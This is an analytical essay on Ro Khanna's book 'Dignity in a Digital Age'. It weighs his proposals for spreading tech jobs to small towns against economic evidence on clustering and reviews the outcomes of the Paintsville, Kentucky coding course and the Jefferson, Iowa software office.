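# Ro Khanna's "Dignity in a Digital Age" and the case for spreading tech jobs

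## The book's case for bringing digital jobs to people

*Dignity in a Digital Age: Making Tech Work for All of Us* is a book by Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives. The son of Indian immigrants, Khanna grew up in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, studied economics and law, and worked in Barack Obama's Commerce Department. He entered Congress in 2017 and co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign. He won a sixth term in November 2026, according to IANS's *Outspoken critic of Trump's tariffs on India, Ro Khanna wins sixth term* (2026), and Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, describes him as a potential presidential contender for 2028. Simon & Schuster published the book on 1 February 2022, with a foreword by the economist Amartya Sen, and the paperback followed a year later as *Progressive Capitalism* (Khanna, 2023). The paperback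 divides Khanna's argument into two parts, on the economy and citizenship. The jobs programme fills most of the first part, and the second includes his Internet Bill of Rights, a set of principles on privacy and access.

### Dignity and the digital divide

The "digital divide" usually means the gap between people who have fast internet, devices and digital skills and people who don't. Khanna cares about both that gap and a wider one in access to digital jobs. A family in Youngstown, Ohio, can have a good connection and still live far from any employer who would pay for digital skills.

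Khanna uses the word "dignity" for what such a family lacks. He defined it as "respect for someone, their agency, their ability to do things" at a conference that From Day One organised and reported on. The idea owes a good deal to Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose capabilities approach judges a society by what its people are able to do and become, not by income alone. Khanna applies this idea to place, arguing that nobody should have to move away from home to get decent work.

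That is a bigger step than it looks. Someone who moves to Seattle and prospers there has gained capabilities too, so the approach doesn't by itself give anyone a right to prosper at home. Khanna's answer is that leaving out of ambition differs from leaving because the town is sinking. His main example is Alex Hughes, who lost his business in eastern Kentucky when coal declined and later became a software developer without moving away. Nussbaum reviewed the book herself, in The Nation's *A Manifesto for Dignity in a Digital Age*, and noted that most of the explicit philosophy in an earlier draft had gone from the finished version. (She also disclosed that she donates to Khanna's campaigns and had commented on drafts.)

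Dignity in this sense also explains why Khanna wants to spread tech jobs as well as redistribute Silicon Valley's wealth. He supports taxing billionaires to pay for things like health care and preschool, but he told The Intercept (2022) that this is not sufficient, because people want to contribute to the modern economy as well as receive a share of it.

### The argument in five steps

Khanna put the jobs case most compactly in a Wall Street Journal essay adapted from the book. He argues that digital jobs are plentiful and well paid but cluster in a few cities, and that having to leave home to get one damages the places people leave and sours national politics. He adds that the pandemic showed people can do much of this work from anywhere. He concludes that government should help the jobs spread.

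In *A Tech Revival for America's Hometowns*, Khanna (2022) forecast 25 million digital jobs in the United States by 2025, more than manufacturing and construction combined, with a median salary of $80,000, nearly double the national average. The 25 million figure depends on a very broad definition of a digital job. In Democracy Now!'s *Dignity in the Digital Age*, Khanna said these jobs run from manufacturing to retail to health care and often need about a year of training, not a degree. His favourite example was a semiconductor plant that Intel had announced for New Albany, Ohio, with 3,000 manufacturing jobs.

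But if a job in a chip factory is a digital job, then comparing digital jobs with manufacturing jobs counts some of the same people on both sides. There is no obvious line between digital jobs and other jobs, since, as Brookings points out, almost every job now involves digital skills. The median salary for the whole group is also a poor guide to what a newcomer with a certificate would earn, because it includes experienced engineers in expensive cities. Hughes started on $42,000 and reached $77,000 only as a lead developer.

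Khanna reports that nearly half of digital service jobs are in ten metropolitan areas, and that nearly 63 of the 100 largest metropolitan areas saw their share of tech jobs fall over the previous decade. He also cites a 2019 report co-published by the Brookings Institution, which found that five cities accounted for 90% of recent growth in "innovation" jobs. These figures cover three different categories of work, and none is the category counted in the 25 million figure. The first figure also means that slightly more than half of digital service jobs were already outside those ten areas. These jobs are concentrated, but much more so in the most advanced industries than in the technical support or appliance software work that Khanna has in mind for small towns.

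Khanna's moral case rests mostly on the third step, which is about harm. He describes young people leaving for good, shops closing, congregations shrinking, and the people who remain reading every morning about a boom elsewhere. To show that their resentment has an economic root, he cites a survey in which 38% of rural white Americans and 45% of urban nonwhite Americans called jobs a big problem in their community, against about 20% of white people in cities and suburbs. He acknowledges that good jobs cannot eliminate racism and that his programme is no cure-all.

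Khanna hopes that colleagues on "distributed teams", with members in different parts of the country, will come to depend on one another and soften. Hughes's team has people in Chicago and Atlanta. But Hughes also told Khanna that he had never seen much divisiveness at home toward the foreign-born doctors and business owners his area relied on, so he is a weak example of someone whose mind changed. The survey is evidence that people want work, but not that a software job makes anyone less bitter about politics. The book's central hope of lessening that bitterness depends on the second claim.

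The argument depends on remote work. Starting in 2020, tech firms ran for a while with almost nobody in the office, which undercut the objection that they needed everyone in one building. Khanna also cites a Harris poll in which nearly 40% of respondents were considering leaving city life for suburbs or rural towns. This evidence shows that employees who already have a job, a reputation and a network can work from a distance. It doesn't show that a company will hire a stranger in Beckley, West Virginia. A job that can go to Beckley can also go to Toronto, and Khanna warns that towns that don't compete for these jobs will lose them there. The Intel plant is unrelated to remote work, because chips can't be made from home.

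Khanna's policy conclusion is that public money should be aimed at particular areas, an approach called place-based policy. Sen sums up the idea in the book's foreword: "Just as people can move to technology, technology can move to people." Many economists would rather help people move to successful cities, where firms and workers gain from being close together. Khanna agrees that Silicon Valley should build more housing, but he told Angwin (2022), a technology journalist, that this would not do enough for the rest of the country. His support for place-based policy has appeal beyond his own wing of politics. Atkinson (2022), in a review also titled *Dignity in a Digital Age*, disliked the book's "anticorporate regulation" but praised its support for disadvantaged workers and regions. Atkinson is not neutral on this point, since his think tank co-published the 2019 report on concentration.

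### The proposals

The essay gives most of the proposals only a few sentences, and Publishers Weekly, in a favourable review titled *Dignity in a Digital Age*, complained that Khanna "glosses over the steps" for some of his reforms. His earlier bill, the *21st Century Jobs Act* (Khanna, 2020), gives definitions, percentages and budgets for several of them. The bill never became law, but it is the best guide to how he thought these proposals would work.

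Khanna proposes a national digital corps, modelled on the Peace Corps. Technologists would spend three to six months at universities, community colleges and local businesses, on a living stipend, helping to build courses and apprenticeships and mentoring new workers. As an example of how they could help, Khanna told PBS NewsHour that Claflin University, a historically Black university in South Carolina, kept sending tech companies students with perfect grades, but the companies didn't hire them. The students had never practised the industry's interviews, in which candidates solve problems at a whiteboard. After young people from the industry worked with them, some got jobs. An outsider can make a small fix like this quickly. Building a course from nothing takes longer, and a technologist who stayed six months would leave before the first class had finished a nine-month course, whereas Peace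 Corps volunteers normally serve two years.

Khanna wants Congress to pay land-grant universities (the public institutions that grew out of an 1862 law), historically Black colleges and colleges with many Hispanic students to develop technical courses with employers. Some would take nine months and end in a certificate. He told The Intercept that training schemes tend to fail because the course has no practical outcome or there is no job at the end of it. He was very sceptical of for-profit providers and wanted government to certify any "boot camp" that takes part. In San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker wants to bring dignity to digital age* (2022), he said automation would not conflict with creating jobs, because AI would do more of the coding and leave work that people could learn in nine months. That forecast has dated, but the land-grant comparison was still in use in 2025,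 when Fortune carried a proposal for a "Digital-AI Land Grant Act".

Khanna wants every school to teach computer science. According to the figures he used, only 47% of US high schools taught it, and only ten states offered it in all grades. The 2020 bill would have required states to set academic standards for computer science, as federal law already does for some other subjects, and authorised $8 billion in grants, mostly to train teachers and write curricula.

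The same grants could pay for computers and networks, but Khanna capped that spending at 20% of each grant, or at most $1.6 billion in total. That is about $32 for each of the roughly 50 million public-school pupils, which might pay for some shared machines in the neediest schools but not a laptop for every child.

Khanna proposes that federal agencies favour bidders that commit to placing 10% of a project's workforce in rural communities. His example is the Defense Department's $10 billion cloud-computing contract, for which Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and IBM competed hard. The policy needs no new fund because the government already spends this money, but much depends on the drafting. The 2020 bill covered only software, and a bidder qualified if 10% of the development took place either in a rural area or in a zip code where most residents belong to a minority. A majority-minority neighbourhood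 in the middle of a big tech city could therefore qualify. The bill also didn't specify how large the preference would be, and one that only broke ties would change few decisions. Khanna described a stronger version to Angwin, with a required percentage of rural, Black or Latino workers as a condition of bidding. He named this and the college grants as his two key policies.

"Dignity in a Digital Age" proposes that government help finance a technology centre near research universities in every state by the end of the decade, each working with businesses on one field such as robotics or synthetic biology. Khanna's 2020 bill proposed at least 10 hubs within two years and no more than 30 within ten, in regions that lacked a leading technology centre. A new federal institute would oversee them with a budget of $900 billion over the decade. At least a fifth of that would go to the local boards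 running the hubs, which is at least $6 billion each if there were 30. The bill also allowed no more than three new boards a year, which made its target of 10 hubs in two years impossible. Going from 30 hubs to one in every state makes the plan easier to sell in Congress but spreads any given budget thinner.

### What a $10,000 tax credit could buy

Khanna also suggests a federal tax credit of up to $10,000 for each tech employee a company hires in a rural area. He mentions that Tulsa, Oklahoma, pays remote workers the same sum to move there.

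For an employee earning the $80,000 median, the full credit is $10,000, or one-eighth of a year's salary, so the company in effect pays $70,000. Suppose the company could fill the post at the same salary in Seattle or in a country town, but expects the rural employee to produce less, perhaps because there are fewer colleagues nearby to learn from. The credit makes the two hires equally attractive if the shortfall is worth $10,000. If the Seattle employee would produce just enough to cover the salary, the rural employee would need to be 87.5% as productive.

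That is for one year. A credit "per tech employee hired" sounds like a single payment, and if the employee stays for four years, the company pays $320,000 in salary and the credit covers a gap of about 3%. The credit makes more difference when salaries are lower. Hughes earned $42,000 at first, and $10,000 is nearly a quarter of that. So the credit would work best for the junior jobs that a nine-month course might lead to, provided companies want junior staff.

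Rural salaries may well be lower already, which makes the credit look weaker. If the company could pay $60,000 in the country town for work that costs $80,000 in Seattle, it would save $20,000 a year without the credit. If it still doesn't hire there, either the drawbacks cost it more than that or the problem isn't cost. It may be unable to find anyone qualified, or the town may lack decent broadband. A single extra payment of $10,000 would sway only companies that were already close to hiring there.

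Some companies would also collect the credit for people they already planned to hire. Khanna told Democracy Now! that the country should aim to have a million rural Americans in digital jobs by 2025. At the full credit, a million hires would cost $10 billion. If half of them would have happened anyway, each additional job would cost $20,000, which could still be a bargain if the job lasts.

The credit in Khanna's 2020 bill was much smaller. It applied only to hiring recipients of a new science scholarship. Employers could claim 5% of the first $50,000 of first-year wages, or 10% for veterans, minority graduates and people working in counties with few college graduates, which comes to up to $2,500 or $5,000 per worker. The bill also capped each employer's total at $10,000 or $20,000 a year, which covered four full credits in either category and would have been negligible for a large tech company.

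### Race and gender

Chapter 3 extends the case for spreading tech jobs from places to people who are underrepresented in the industry. Khanna reports that nearly 20% of computer science graduates are Black or Latino, but that they make up fewer than 10% of technical employees at the big tech companies. Those companies' workforces are also 70% male. Less than 3% of US venture capital goes to Black or Latino entrepreneurs. Khanna also describes how Ifeoma Ozoma faced retaliation at Pinterest after criticising racism there.

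These numbers are hard to reconcile with a programme that relies so heavily on training, because the graduates already have degrees and the companies are not hiring them in proportion. Claflin University's *Tech needs more people from HBCUs, Khanna says* reports that Khanna said much the same there in April 2022, attributing the disconnect to the companies' recruiting and partnerships. (HBCUs are historically Black colleges and universities.) If he's right, the contract preference would address the problem better than another training course. Bringing tech jobs to a city may also do little for many of its Black residents, because, as Khanna observes, the extra local work those jobs create tends not to reach people in segregated neighbourhoods far from the city's tech centre.

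Khanna's remedy is partnerships between tech companies and historically Black colleges, and he has kept working on them. A Google-funded programme that he led at Jackson State University in Mississippi gave its first 35 students $5,000 each for a ten-month course, and another 12 had started the next round when Katsha (2025) reported on it in *California Congressman's New Program Is Helping HBCU Students Break Into Silicon Valley*. Khanna told Democracy Now! that his target was a million Black Americans in digital jobs by 2025.

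Khanna also wants Black entrepreneurs to own some of the companies. Napsha (2022), in *Dignity in a Digital Age by Ro Khanna*, highlights his hope for a "Black Tech Street" in Tulsa, a name that recalls Black Wall Street, the business district a white mob destroyed there in 1921. The racial gap that troubles Khanna most is in wealth, which he puts at ten to one, and the great fortunes in Silicon Valley have come from owning shares in companies rather than from salaries.

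## Whether jobs can be drawn away from the big tech cities

Many economists think a tech job would become less productive if it moved from San Jose to a small town, which makes spreading these jobs harder to defend. Programmers in a big tech city can change employers without moving house, hear what other firms are trying and find someone who has already solved an unusual problem. Employers there have thousands of experienced people to hire from. These advantages lead firms and skilled workers in one industry to gather in a few cities, which economists call clustering. If the advantages are large, dispersing the industry reduces the country's output, and the same money might do more good if it were spent on helping people move.

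### The argument for big cities

As Nussbaum noted in her review for The Nation, Khanna's opponent in the book is Paul Krugman, a Nobel-winning economist who expects growth to stay in the big cities. In *The Gambler's Ruin of Small Cities (Wonkish)*, Krugman asks what purpose small cities serve. They once served the farmers around them. As farming shrank, many survived by specialising, and luck played a large part. Rochester, New York, milled flour and then sold seeds. In 1853 a German immigrant named John Jacob Bausch began making monocles there. The city's knowledge of lenses presumably helped Eastman Kodak get started, and Xerox came later. Krugman compares a small city to a gambler with little money, who will eventually hit a losing streak long enough to end the game, whereas a large city can survive several industries that don't lead to new ones.

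Krugman was gloomier in a column carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2019), arguing that nobody knows how to reverse rural decline. West Germany put $1.7 trillion into the former East, more than $100,000 per person, and young people still leave. More than a quarter of East German men voted for the far right in 2017. That should worry Khanna, who hopes jobs will lessen political bitterness, but the former East still lags, so its vote isn't evidence of how people vote once good jobs arrive.

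Krugman thinks the social costs of letting small cities collapse may justify regional policy, and he called the Democrats' attempts to revive rural America "certainly worth trying" (Krugman 2023). He and Khanna disagree mostly about how likely such efforts are to succeed.

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti used the patent records of 109,846 people to measure how clustering affects inventors' productivity. The ten largest clusters held 69% of US inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors. Talented people may simply prefer those cities, so Moretti followed the same inventors over time and found that they produced more and better patents after moving to a larger cluster.

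In a 2019 version of the paper, the elasticity was about 0.066, so doubling the size of a cluster raises each inventor's output by about 5%. By the same formula, an inventor who moves to a cluster one-tenth the size produces about 14% fewer patents, a little more than the 12.5% shortfall that Khanna's tax credit could offset for a year. By the same version's estimate, spreading inventors equally across all cities would cut the country's patents by about 11%.

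Nobody proposes to spread them equally, and patent holders are probably the workers who gain most from having other experts nearby, so the estimate is weak evidence about technical support jobs. But Moretti also studied the shrinking of the high-tech cluster in Rochester, one of the cities that Khanna wants to turn into a hub. Kodak's decline after 1996 roughly halved the cluster, and inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about 21% less productive relative to inventors elsewhere.

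According to Fortune (2019), Moretti's remedy is to build much more housing in successful cities so that more people can afford to live there. Eduardo Porter argued in the New York Times for helping the residents of struggling towns to move. Gallardo tried to rebut that argument in *Times' Rural Economics Analysis Omits a Wealth of Options*. Housing is part of the problem. Goff cites research by Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag, who argue that high prices in rich cities have kept low-income workers out or driven them away.

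Goff also cites David Autor's finding that the extra pay large cities offer workers without degrees fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. This is the best evidence against relying on migration. Someone without a degree who moves from eastern Kentucky to San Francisco now gets a much smaller raise than they would have in 1990. Cheaper housing would lower that person's rent but wouldn't restore the raise.

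In a February 2026 conversation with Krugman, *Talking With Ro Khanna* (Krugman, 2026), Khanna supported federal grants for cities that reform their zoning to allow more building. He also rejected the idea that tech was leaving Silicon Valley, which he said had about 37 times as much venture capital as Austin. Khanna was defending his own district, but the figure helps Krugman's side of the argument, because investors' money was still in Silicon Valley six years after offices emptied. AI has so far followed a similar pattern. Muro and Methkupally (2025) found in *Mapping the AI economy* that the Bay Area had 13% of all AI job postings, though the recent boom was beginning to reach more cities.

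### Khanna's answer

Khanna proposes that mid-sized cities such as Erie, Rochester and Columbus become tech hubs. People in smaller towns would connect to them, often by working from home or in a satellite office. Khanna concedes a good deal to Krugman here, because a hub is itself a cluster. The plan also gives small towns a more plausible role than competing with Seattle. A company in Columbus could open an office an hour away, and staff there could drive to Columbus when they needed to.

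Khanna also argues that economists undervalue home. He writes about weekend meals with grandparents and about people who turn down a better career to look after an ageing parent. An economist can accept all this and still oppose a subsidy. If moving would raise someone's pay by $12,000 a year, but living near family is worth $15,000 a year to them, they are better off staying and need no subsidy to do so.

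The better argument for public money is that people who leave a town impose losses on those who stay. When a young family leaves, the school loses pupils and the shop loses customers, but the family has no reason to count those losses when it decides. If enough families go, the people who stayed lose much of what they stayed for. Krugman makes much the same point about the social costs of collapse, so this is the part of Khanna's case that is hardest to dismiss. It would be stronger if he had estimated those costs, because without a figure nobody can tell whether $10,000 per job is too much or far too little.

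Khanna also cites a Roanoke Times poll in which 90% of people in southwest Virginia supported Amazon's second headquarters in Arlington, on the other side of the state, compared with 72% in the Arlington area. He takes this as a sign that rural people want tech jobs. But Arlington is part of metropolitan Washington, so the poll shows rural support for the kind of big-city growth he wants to balance.

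Two political scientists who reviewed the book objected that Khanna treats place as only physical. They agree that people should be able to keep their roots, but think he undervalues virtual spaces, where people can try out other ways of living. The objection has some merit, since Khanna himself expects colleagues who meet mainly online to change how they see one another. But much of his argument is about things like local hospitals, which an online community can't keep open.

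### Where the 90% figure comes from

Khanna's most striking statistic is that five cities took 90% of the growth in innovation jobs. It comes from Atkinson, Muro and Whiton (2019), *The Case for Growth Centers*, a report by Brookings and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). They counted 13 industries in which research spending exceeds $20,000 per worker and at least 45% of workers are in science and technical occupations. The list includes software publishing and semiconductors, as well as aircraft, drugs and pesticides. It omits computer systems design, the official category that covers custom programming, so it probably excludes firms like the one that trained Alex Hughes.

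The metropolitan areas of Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego took 90% of the growth in innovation jobs from 2005 to 2017, a shorter period than the "recent decades" Khanna mentions. Their share of all innovation jobs rose from 17.6% to 22.8%, so more than three-quarters of the jobs were still elsewhere in 2017. These figures imply that the whole sector grew by only 7 or 8% in twelve years. Because these industries employ about 3% of American workers, that growth amounted to roughly 300,000 jobs nationwide.

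Innovation jobs are still concentrated in a few places. Employment in these industries barely changed in the 343 metropolitan areas with the fewest innovation jobs. Output per worker was roughly 50% higher in the 20 largest centres (about $371,000) than in the bottom three-quarters of metropolitan areas ($246,000). That gap is far larger than one would expect from Moretti's estimates, probably because the biggest centres also have different firms and people. Atkinson and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between concentration and output per worker in basic manufacturing and health care, so ordinary digital jobs in those industries may lose less productivity if they are spread out.

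The report proposed spending about $100 billion over ten years to build up eight to ten "growth centers". Each would receive up to $700 million a year for research, and help with training, business finance and city-centre development. Part of the reasoning is that companies face a coordination problem. None wants to be the only large tech employer in Indianapolis, but many might be happy there if the others came too. The report also suggested relaxing antitrust law so that firms could choose new locations together.

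Atkinson and colleagues' history of existing clusters gives the plan some support. Defence money helped to build both Boston's electronics industry and Silicon Valley, and in 1992 Santa Clara County received more in prime defence contracts per head than any other US county. But these are all places that succeeded, and Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from North Carolina's Research Triangle Park, Washington didn't make the investments to create tech hubs. They also argue that when Silicon Valley becomes too expensive, companies often expand in Bangalore or Vancouver instead of Detroit. Where that is true, a new American hub takes little from the old ones, and the losses Moretti describes matter less.

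The plan considered only places with at least 500,000 people, substantial university research and a location at least 100 miles from an existing centre, which ruled out most struggling towns. Thirty-five places qualified, including Columbus and Rochester, but Erie is much too small. Axios' *Kick-starting tech hubs beyond the usual-suspect cities* (2019) quoted Mark Muro, who co-wrote the report, as saying that it was not "an attempt to put 300 troubled places on a Silicon Valley pathway". With a centre in every state, as Khanna advocated in his essay, $100 billion would provide $2 billion each instead of $10 billion. That may be too little to solve the coordination problem anywhere.

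Robert Atkinson, the report's lead author, is also the president of ITIF, according to ITIF's *Nation Can Spread Growth Across Country by Investing in Innovation Centers* (2019). In his review of the book, Atkinson praised Khanna's hub plan, which is a version of his own proposal, and openly credited ITIF with it.

### Tulsa's $10,000 grants

Tulsa Remote pays remote workers $10,000 to move to Tulsa, Oklahoma, and stay for at least a year. Khanna attributes the grants to the city, but the George Kaiser Family Foundation, a private charity, funded them. His figure of "more than 250" arrivals was also out of date. According to Brookings, the programme received over 20,000 applications in its first two recruitment waves and had relocated 763 people by June 2021. Nemecek gives a later total of 3,475, of whom 96% completed the year and 70%, or about 2,400 people, still lived in Tulsa. Tulsa Remote's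 *Transforming & Strengthening Together* (2025) reports that another 504 joined in 2025.

Prithwiraj Choudhury, then at Harvard Business School, found that the movers had higher incomes after allowing for living costs and did more in their local community. Fortune (2023) reported that they also perceived no loss in productivity. The productivity finding gives some support to the view that clustering is overrated, but it rests only on the workers' own judgement.

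Estimates of what Tulsa itself gained vary widely. Economic Innovation Group's *Workers incentivized to relocate to Tulsa bring a near-14x return* compared the programme's cost with new local earnings, which include a newcomer's salary from the day of arrival. It forecast about 5,000 additional jobs by 2025. Tim Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, applied a stricter test by measuring the benefits to other residents. The Upjohn Institute's *Each dollar spent drawing remote workers to Tulsa delivers $4 benefit* puts these benefits at more than four times the cost, and the cost per job at $36,000, against $218,000 for typical business incentives.

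Bartik's estimate is more useful to a city that pays people to move there, because it measures the benefit to existing residents. But *Tulsa Remote's Benefits for Other Tulsa Residents* (Bartik 2025) lists Tulsa Remote as a sponsor, and the survey that Brookings reported was also a partnership with the programme. Yoo (2024) used an event study, which tracks how a local economy changes around the time a policy begins. Yoo found that the programme attracted remote workers and that local services grew, but wholesale trade shrank. Newcomers buy meals from Tulsa's restaurants but can buy goods such as computers from anywhere, so some residents gain much more than others.

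The grants work, at least for a city of Tulsa's size. But they are an odd example to use in support of Khanna's programme, because they pay people to leave one place for another. Existing Tulsa residents who benefit are more likely to get jobs in cafés than in software. Remote workers also move more often than commuters do, so a town that attracts them may not keep them. And 2,400 people are too few to turn a metropolitan area of about a million into a tech hub.

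### The federal Tech Hubs programme

When Khanna's essay appeared in January 2022, the Senate had already passed a bill he had worked on with Chuck Schumer and two Republicans, which included money for regional hubs. A version became law that August in the CHIPS and Science Act, which authorised $10 billion for the hubs over five years. Congress has to provide authorised money separately, and by the end of 2024 it had provided about $1 billion.

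The Commerce Department named 31 Tech Hubs in October 2023 and awarded 12 of them a total of about $504 million the following July. The winners included Tulsa, for autonomous systems, and a semiconductor hub shared by Rochester, Buffalo and Syracuse. Columbus and Erie got nothing. The average award was $42 million, about what one growth center would have received for research every three weeks under the 2019 plan.

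In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced another $210 million for six more hubs, including one in Birmingham, Alabama. In May the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew those awards, calling the process rushed and unfair, and promised a new competition with winners in early 2026. A region can't persuade companies to commit for ten years if its own funding may be withdrawn within four months. If the 12 funded hubs disappoint, that will be weak evidence against the theory behind them, because nobody has yet tried it at close to the proposed scale.

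### Fibre and rural broadband

Hubs and satellite offices are of little use to a town without a decent internet connection, and Khanna wanted every community to have affordable high-speed access by 2025. He supports federal grants to municipalities, co-operatives or private companies, with priority for fibre-optic cable in rural areas. In a passage Atkinson quotes, Khanna says telecom lobbyists oppose this because subsidised public fibre would force companies with old copper lines to upgrade.

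Atkinson replies that government should set performance standards for internet connections without choosing the technology. He argues that cable, 5G wireless and even telephone wires can be very fast, and that average US speeds had been rising by more than 30% a year. He accepts public networks where no private company will build even with a subsidy, but considers a general preference for them ideological. ITIF receives money from telecom companies, which have a stake in the policy.

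He is right that a household needs a good connection rather than a particular kind of wire. Khanna's examples of remote-work tools, such as Zoom and Slack, need only a few megabits per second, which cable supplies easily. Telephone wires are a poor example, though, because their speed falls with distance from the exchange, and rural houses are often far from it. The best argument for fibre is that it lasts for decades and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A performance test would favour cheaper technologies unless it took into account what a line will deliver in 2045.

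The 2021 infrastructure law created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, whose original rules gave priority to fibre. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed that preference and told states to choose the cheapest bids that met minimum standards, including download speeds of 100 megabits per second. States had 90 days to rerun their competitions.

Fibre still won most locations in the revised plans, but satellite and fixed wireless gained a good deal. The administration began approving the plans in November 2025 and estimated savings of about $21 billion, but did not settle what states could do with the money. So Khanna's deadline passed with the largest broadband programme still mostly unbuilt. The new rules are close to what Atkinson had asked for, and they will connect more homes per dollar. But some of those homes will get satellite service,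 while the earlier rules would have favoured fibre that could serve them for decades.

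## What the training programmes and rural offices delivered

Khanna had two working examples before he wrote the book: a coding course in Paintsville, Kentucky, and a software office in Jefferson, Iowa. He visited both when it was too early to know how they would turn out.

### The coding course in Paintsville

Paintsville, a town of about 4,300 people, is in eastern Kentucky, where the number of working coal miners fell from more than 15,000 in 2008 to about 3,700 by early 2017, according to Louisville Public Media's *Silicon Hollow*. In 2016 Interapt, a Louisville mobile app company, began teaching local people to write apps. Trainees took 16 weeks of paid classes at a community college and then a 16-week paid internship, and Interapt was to hire those who finished. Three government bodies provided $2.75 million for the programme.

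About 800 people applied for 50 places. The pay of $400 a week mattered because most coding schools charge their students. Alex Hughes, the developer Khanna uses as his main example, told Paul Solman of PBS NewsHour that he couldn't afford to go back to school because he had a family.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that 35 people had graduated by the time Khanna visited Paintsville in March 2017. One was Sean Crowl, who had expected to become a Walmart cashier after the local Kmart closed and was now building apps as an intern. Khanna said he would go home and urge tech leaders to invest. The 35 had finished the classes, but the promised permanent jobs had not yet come.

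Four months later, Bolar (2017) published much worse figures from the agency that administered the grant, in *$2 Million Obama-Era Program Gets 17 People Jobs*. Bolar's outlet belonged to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted to abolish one of the programme's funders. But the agency gave similar figures to Becker, who reported them for a public radio station in *Coal Country Tech Job Program Heads For New Round*. Interapt stood by its own figures.

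| Whose figures | Reported by | Started | Finished | Tech jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant administrator, July 2017 | Bolar | 49 | 30 reached the internship | 17 |
| Interapt, July 2017 | Bolar | not given | not given | 25 offers from Interapt |
| Grant administrator, August 2017 | Becker | 54 | not given | 21, full-time and unsubsidised |
| Interapt's founder, July 2021 | Solman | 50 | 35 | 35, all still in tech |

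The administrator had fallen out with Interapt and had reason to blame it, but these numbers are easier to believe because they made the administrator's own programme look bad. The founder claimed that all 35 were still in tech five years later. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Bolar found a graduate working in a factory in 2017, unless the graduate later returned to programming.

Khanna has said that training schemes fail when there is no job at the end. In this scheme, a single company had promised the jobs. It hired 13 of the 30 interns, and the rest had few other tech employers to turn to. Jeff Whitehead, who ran the administering agency, told Becker that the next round would need a wider range of employers. He added that "if we hadn't had the humongous expectation, we'd be pretty happy".

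According to documents that Bolar obtained, spending on the Interapt partnership came to $1.98 million, or about $94,000 for each of the 21 jobs. More than $860,000 of it covered Interapt's staff and management fees. Interapt also billed the agency $5,200 a month for a five-bedroom house with a swimming pool, where its staff stayed. Dividing the whole grant of nearly $3 million by 21 gives about $140,000 per job, which is too high for the first class because the agency had planned to train up to 200 people and still had money left.

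Could $94,000 be worth it? One graduate, Travis Tressler, had been making $10 an hour, or about $21,000 a year for full-time work. Hughes started on $42,000. Someone who made the same jump would earn back the $94,000 in about four and a half years, assuming that the job lasted and that they would otherwise have stayed on $10 an hour. This leaves out trainees who found better work outside tech. It also leaves out any who ended up worse off, such as a woman who said she had quit another job on an instructor's advice and was then cut after three weeks. (Interapt said she left of her own accord.)

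Interapt continued the training elsewhere and changed the course. By 2021 the course took 2,000 hours, or a full year, longer than the nine months Khanna has in mind for some of his certificates. In a later presentation to Kentucky legislators, Interapt reported that 95% of trainees graduate and 98% of graduates get a placement. The company was seeking a share of the state's IT projects at the time. Its business includes placing apprentices with clients, so a "placement" may not be the kind of permanent job the administrator was counting.

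### The office in Jefferson

Jefferson, a town of about 4,200 people an hour from Des Moines, was a better place to try the idea. It already had fast internet, was renovating its main square and had voted to fund a new high school and career academy. A local engineer, Chris Deal, suggested to Pillar Technology, a software firm based in Columbus, Ohio, that it open an office there. In December 2018, the Christian Science Monitor's *Why Big Tech's congressman is betting on Iowa* reported that the plan was for 25 to 35 jobs paying between $55,000 and $75,000, in a town where the median household made just under $45,000.

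Khanna heard about the project that summer, questioned Pillar's Linc Kroeger for two hours and asked how he could help. In December he brought executives from Microsoft and LinkedIn to Jefferson, and some of the visitors promised money for scholarships and a computer lab.

Accenture, a global consulting firm that had by then bought Pillar, opened the office in September 2019. *A day of celebration for The Forge in Jefferson* (Riley, 2019) lists the US Department of Agriculture, the state and the city among the financing partners. Khanna told the crowd that Kroeger, Deal and Jefferson had "cracked the code for technology to rural America". Accenture hadn't hired anyone yet. *Jefferson draws a crowd at Rural Forge opening* (Hayden, 2019) reported that the office had room for 30 people but that Accenture didn't know whether it would hire that many.

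Students were to take a software course at a community college, train with Accenture for four months, and then apply for jobs. Corteva, an agricultural company, paid for 25 scholarships. Some time after the opening, Iowa Farm Bureau's *Silicon Valley in the prairie* reported that the office had one employee, who was working with local schools. Kroeger now hoped for up to 30 jobs over five years, depending on demand.

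National coverage was more confident. Early in 2021, the Washington Post's *Can a California Democrat connect the coasts with the heartland?* said the office "will create 30 coding jobs", when four students had enrolled. About a month later, the Star Tribune's *When Big Tech meets farm country* (2021), written by a member of several rural development boards in Iowa, forecast up to three dozen.

The pandemic had shut Accenture's offices. Three groups of students did an internship, which by then paid $20 an hour, but only one student applied for the apprenticeship that followed, according to Raccoon Valley Radio, a local station. The expected salary had dropped to between $40,000 and $50,000. The number of people Accenture hired in Jefferson is unclear, but it was far below 30. Raccoon Valley Radio later reported that layoffs at Accenture had ended the project and that a coworking company had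 moved into the building. Kroeger was still looking for a permanent tenant.

In 2018 Khanna said that Jefferson needed to succeed before he could think about repeating the model. It didn't succeed. The pandemic was partly bad luck, but on the book's theory it should have helped, because companies learned that their staff could work from anywhere. However, a company whose staff all work from home has little reason to keep an office in a small town. The coworking space suits remote work better, and Deal says some people have called it the one thing they still needed before moving to Jefferson. But people who bring a job with them, like Tulsa's newcomers, don't create a software job for a local school-leaver.

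### The missing comparison

The course may not have created all 21 of the tech jobs in eastern Kentucky. Interapt accepted about one in 16 applicants, after a coding test. One trainee had taught maths for 13 years, and Hughes had run his own business. Some trainees would have found decent work anyway. Unemployment in the county around Paintsville fell from 10.1% in January 2017 to 8% in May, though part of that was probably seasonal.

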